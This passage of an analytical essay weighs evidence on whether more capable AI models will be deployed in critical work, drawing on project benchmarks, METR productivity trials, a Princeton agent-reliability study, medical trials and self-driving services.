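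In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for most work, reached about 21 per cent.

This index is closer to deployment than an exam is. Clients wrote the briefs for work they wanted done, the files are as untidy as real ones, and a half-finished product counts as a failure. But the index leaves out projects that require teamwork or conversation with the client, so it doesn't measure what is lost when people use a model. A client can also reject a bad animation with little harm done, whereas a bad command to a valve may do damage before anyone checks it.

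Todd admits to overlooking at first that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as a rise from 10 to 20. By that measure, the best score on the index doubled four times in 13 months. Counting doublings works well for low scores, but critical systems need scores near 100, which cannot double, so the more relevant measure is how fast the last failures disappear.

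Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an operator needed an agent to fail on only one project in 10,000. Two simple extrapolations from the same two scores give very different dates:

| Assumption | Change over the 13 months | Time until one failure in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The failure rate keeps falling by the same proportion | From 97.5% to 58.7% | About 19 years |
| The odds of success keep growing by the same factor | 27-fold | About 3 years |

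Neither is a forecast, and both fit the data perfectly because there are only two points. People who expect dependable models soon and people who expect a long wait can therefore both cite the index.

### Developers who were slower with AI

People who doubt that a model's ability translates into useful work often cite a trial by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports on 16 developers who did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. The developers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

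That result is now dated, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. METR began a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025 and described it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers who had taken part in the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more.

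METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The change from slower to faster is consistent with better models, but the returning developers also had months of practice, and both intervals include zero effect. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from the models and how much from the users. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which has less to do with the model and is a good reason for hospitals and armed forces to measure time savings rather than ask staff to estimate them.

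### Slower progress in reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) tested whether agents become more dependable as they become more accurate. The Princeton team ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the team used the 26 tasks whose answers other researchers had verified. Each model attempted every task five times, then again with reworded requests, failing tools and altered data formats.

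| Dimension | What it measures | Change in recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated attempts give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost | Little |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives faults, new formats and rewording | Already near the maximum for faults and formats, modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Better on average, but no better on GAIA at telling successes from failures |
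| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | Markedly fewer violations |

Rabanser and colleagues average the first three dimensions into one score and report safety separately, so that good average behaviour can't hide a rare disaster. Over 24 months of releases, the combined score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily. An earlier version of the study, covering 14 models and 18 months, found a starker contrast, which Cognizant's *Beyond the agent harness* (2026) summarises as reliability improving at one-seventh the rate of accuracy on a customer service benchmark. That ratio is probably out of date, because the later version adds newer models and describes the reliability gains on that benchmark as moderate.

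Anyone who wants to automate only the easy cases needs an agent that is less confident when it is wrong, and good calibration does not guarantee this. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time and always reports 70 per cent confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. On GAIA, the confidence of some of the newest models had become a worse guide to which answers were wrong.

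Consistency is harder to interpret than it looks. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Two agents can both be right 60 per cent of the time but differ widely in consistency. One always solves the same six tasks in ten and fails the other four, so its consistency is 1. The other solves each task on three attempts out of five, so its consistency is 0.04. The first is far easier to deploy, because the operator can find out which tasks it fails and avoid giving it those.

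But an agent that always fails a task also scores 1. As it improves, its score falls to 0 when it succeeds half the time, and returns to 1 only when it always succeeds. A model that has just learned to solve hard problems some of the time can therefore look less reliable than one that never solves them. Part of the flat trend may come from this, and part from robustness measures that were already close to their maximum.

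Rabanser and colleagues address the objection that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. They accept that a perfectly accurate model would be consistent, but argue that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They acknowledge that their study has limits, including its use of a single scaffold for each benchmark and a language model to judge safety. The study also predates GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Narayanan, are prominent advocates of the view that organisations determine how quickly AI is adopted, although anyone can repeat the study's measurements.

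### Why small gains can add up

Cognizant, which sells AI services, points out that a ten-step job with 95 per cent reliability at each step succeeds only about 60 per cent of the time. The same arithmetic also works in the model's favour. If each step succeeds or fails independently, small gains per step make a very large difference to long jobs:

| Success at each step | Ten steps | 100 steps |
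|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

This may explain why agents seemed to improve so suddenly. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) cites METR's early figures, in which models succeeded on fewer than 10 per cent of tasks that took people more than about four hours. According to Todd, models passed three hours at 80 per cent success in April 2026, while most forecasters had expected this at the end of the year.

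METR's results are compatible with the Princeton study because the two measure different things. METR fixes the success rate and measures how long the tasks can be, while Rabanser and colleagues examine how an agent behaves when it repeats the same task. A model can take on much longer tasks and still succeed only four times in five. An assistant with that success rate can be very useful if somebody checks its work, but the rate is far below what engineers require of a shutdown system.

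Steps in real work are not independent either. Agents can notice a mistake and correct it, or get stuck and repeat it. Albayaydh and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail and found that models that can do each part of a task often fail to combine the parts. In a test of planning trips under many constraints, GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6 per cent of the time. Stronger reasoning models reached about 10 per cent, and the best combination of such a model with separate checking software reached about 65 per cent. These models are old, but most of the gain came from the checking software, which an operator can add without waiting for a new model.

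### How much ability goes unused

As evidence for an overhang, OpenAI reports that a typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing for reasoning as a typical user. Its *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) adds that some countries use three times as much per person as others. These figures measure how much people use the product. A power user may have harder problems to solve, and seven times the computing may not produce seven times the value.

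Mollick has more direct evidence, though it is anecdotal. Mollick (2026) claims in *The Overhang* that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 can already do weeks of human work "when properly guided and harnessed". A later essay, *The Organizational AI Gap*, describes companies in which executives say that a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, but the companies as a whole have not had a similar boom. The small teams quickly finish projects that dozens of people had spent months on, but they intrude on the work of legal, marketing, engineering and sales departments, which causes strain and infighting. Mollick adds that a company whose 10,000 employees each have a powerful model has 10,000 private accounts, with no advantage to the organisation.

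That account supports OpenAI's claim about unused ability, but it favors the remedy proposed by Kapoor and colleagues. Training more employees to work like the small teams would probably cause more of these conflicts unless the company also changed how it divides and coordinates work.

People also respond to better models, which complicates the idea that users hold AI back. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that business users send three times as many requests to large reasoning models as they did seven months earlier. Growth was faster where models had gained more on GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks. This is a correlation, and request counts don't measure results, but it suggests that some people had been waiting for a good enough model.

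Hospital studies are better tests because researchers could see what happened when the model stayed the same. At Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, coaching and a faster tool halved the share of visits that ended with an unresolved serious warning. At Boston Children's Hospital, few of the people who avoided the chatbot asked for better answers. Both results fit the idea of an overhang. But researchers could not show that more patients recovered at Penda, so using the model's ability more fully was not enough, at least over the period and with the number of patients studied.

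The word "overhang" also covers very different cases. A doctor who ignores a correct warning wastes a capability the hospital has paid for. But a utility that keeps a language model away from its reactor's shutdown system may be right to do so, because nobody has shown that the model fails rarely enough.

### Trials of yesterday's models

Most of the medical evidence is about models people no longer use, which gives those who expect better models to close the gap a strong objection to it. The Oxford study of the public, published in 2026, tested three models from 2024. The Penda trial, also published in 2026, tested GPT-4o, released in May 2024. The kidney specialists had access to GPT-5, released in August 2025. By December 2026, all of these models were well behind the leading ones.

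In the early METR data, the length of tasks that models could handle doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a two-year lag means using a model when newer ones can handle tasks roughly ten times as long.

Researchers can shorten some of the delay by publishing sooner, but part of it comes from what they measure. A trial that follows patients for 14 days takes at least that long regardless of the model, and measuring rare outcomes requires tens of thousands of patients. Approval, recruitment and analysis add months. If trials take two years and leading models change every few months, there will almost never be a completed trial of the current model.

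Trials of older models are still informative if readers separate the model's mistakes from the trial's other findings. In the Oxford study, the models alone named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. A perfect model would have added only about five points, so weak medical knowledge cannot explain why most users finished with no relevant condition. The models' failure to ask for missing facts can explain some of it, and newer models or better instructions could change that. Similarly, reviewers judged over 90 per cent of the serious warnings in the Penda trial to be sound.

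Because trials lag behind model releases, their results can also make a new model seem safer than it is. A successful trial of an old model doesn't show that its replacement is safe, and users may check a more fluent model less carefully. One solution is to let the model change during a trial, under rules written in advance. The results would then apply to a hospital that updates its model in the same way, although they would provide less evidence about any single version.

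### What a better model would change

Each new release should reduce only those problems in critical work that come from the model itself. Others come from the people and rules around the model, or from the process it is supposed to improve.

| Problem | Main source | Likely effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing instead of declining | Model | Large, and already visible in some models |
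| Leaving out a danger nobody asked about | Model and its instructions | Probably large, but uneven between developers |
| Users leaving out relevant facts | Users and model | Partial, if the model asks good questions |
| Doctors overruling correct advice | Users | Small, and each wrong overruling costs more |
| No proof that failures are rare enough | Evidence | Small, because each new version needs new tests |
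| Rules against use in safety functions | Regulators and operators | None until they change the rules |
| Data that the model may not see | Site policy | Small, unless a strong model can run on site |
| Repairs waiting for maintainers | Process | None from finding more flaws, possibly large from writing good repairs |
| Illnesses that clear up without treatment | Outcome | None |

The classification is a judgement, and several rows could change. For instance, better explanations from a model may persuade more doctors, and regulators may relax a rule once operators have years of good records. The US Air Force's planning tools seem to have improved between two experiments in 2025, but even perfect plans would still have to go through the other steps of the planning cycle.

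The invented hospital from the start, where a model warns doctors about kidney damage, shows how far a better model might get on its own. It changed the outcome for about 27 patients in 1,000. Suppose a new model can do the task in 99 per cent of cases instead of 95, obtains the necessary facts in 90 per cent instead of 80 by asking for missing tests, and notices more of what doctors would have missed, so that its advice changes 60 per cent of their actions instead of 50. Doctors still act on 70 per cent of the warnings, and one patient in ten still benefits:

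0.99 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.037

That is 37 patients in 1,000, an improvement of about 40 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if the model had only stopped making errors on the task. Better models can therefore help much more than you would expect from their benchmark scores. But to get far beyond 37 in 1,000, the hospital would have to change how doctors respond to warnings, or use the model on patients who would benefit more from a different decision.

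Self-driving cars show that software can act alone in safety-critical work on a large scale. Stanford HAI reports that Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week across five American cities in 2025, and that the Chinese service Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides. The cars use different technology from chatbots. Most operate in places with good weather, and remote staff can take over when necessary. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the cars still meet resistance despite being safer than human drivers. More capable software made these services possible, but the operators also limited where the cars drive, and each new city still has to allow them.
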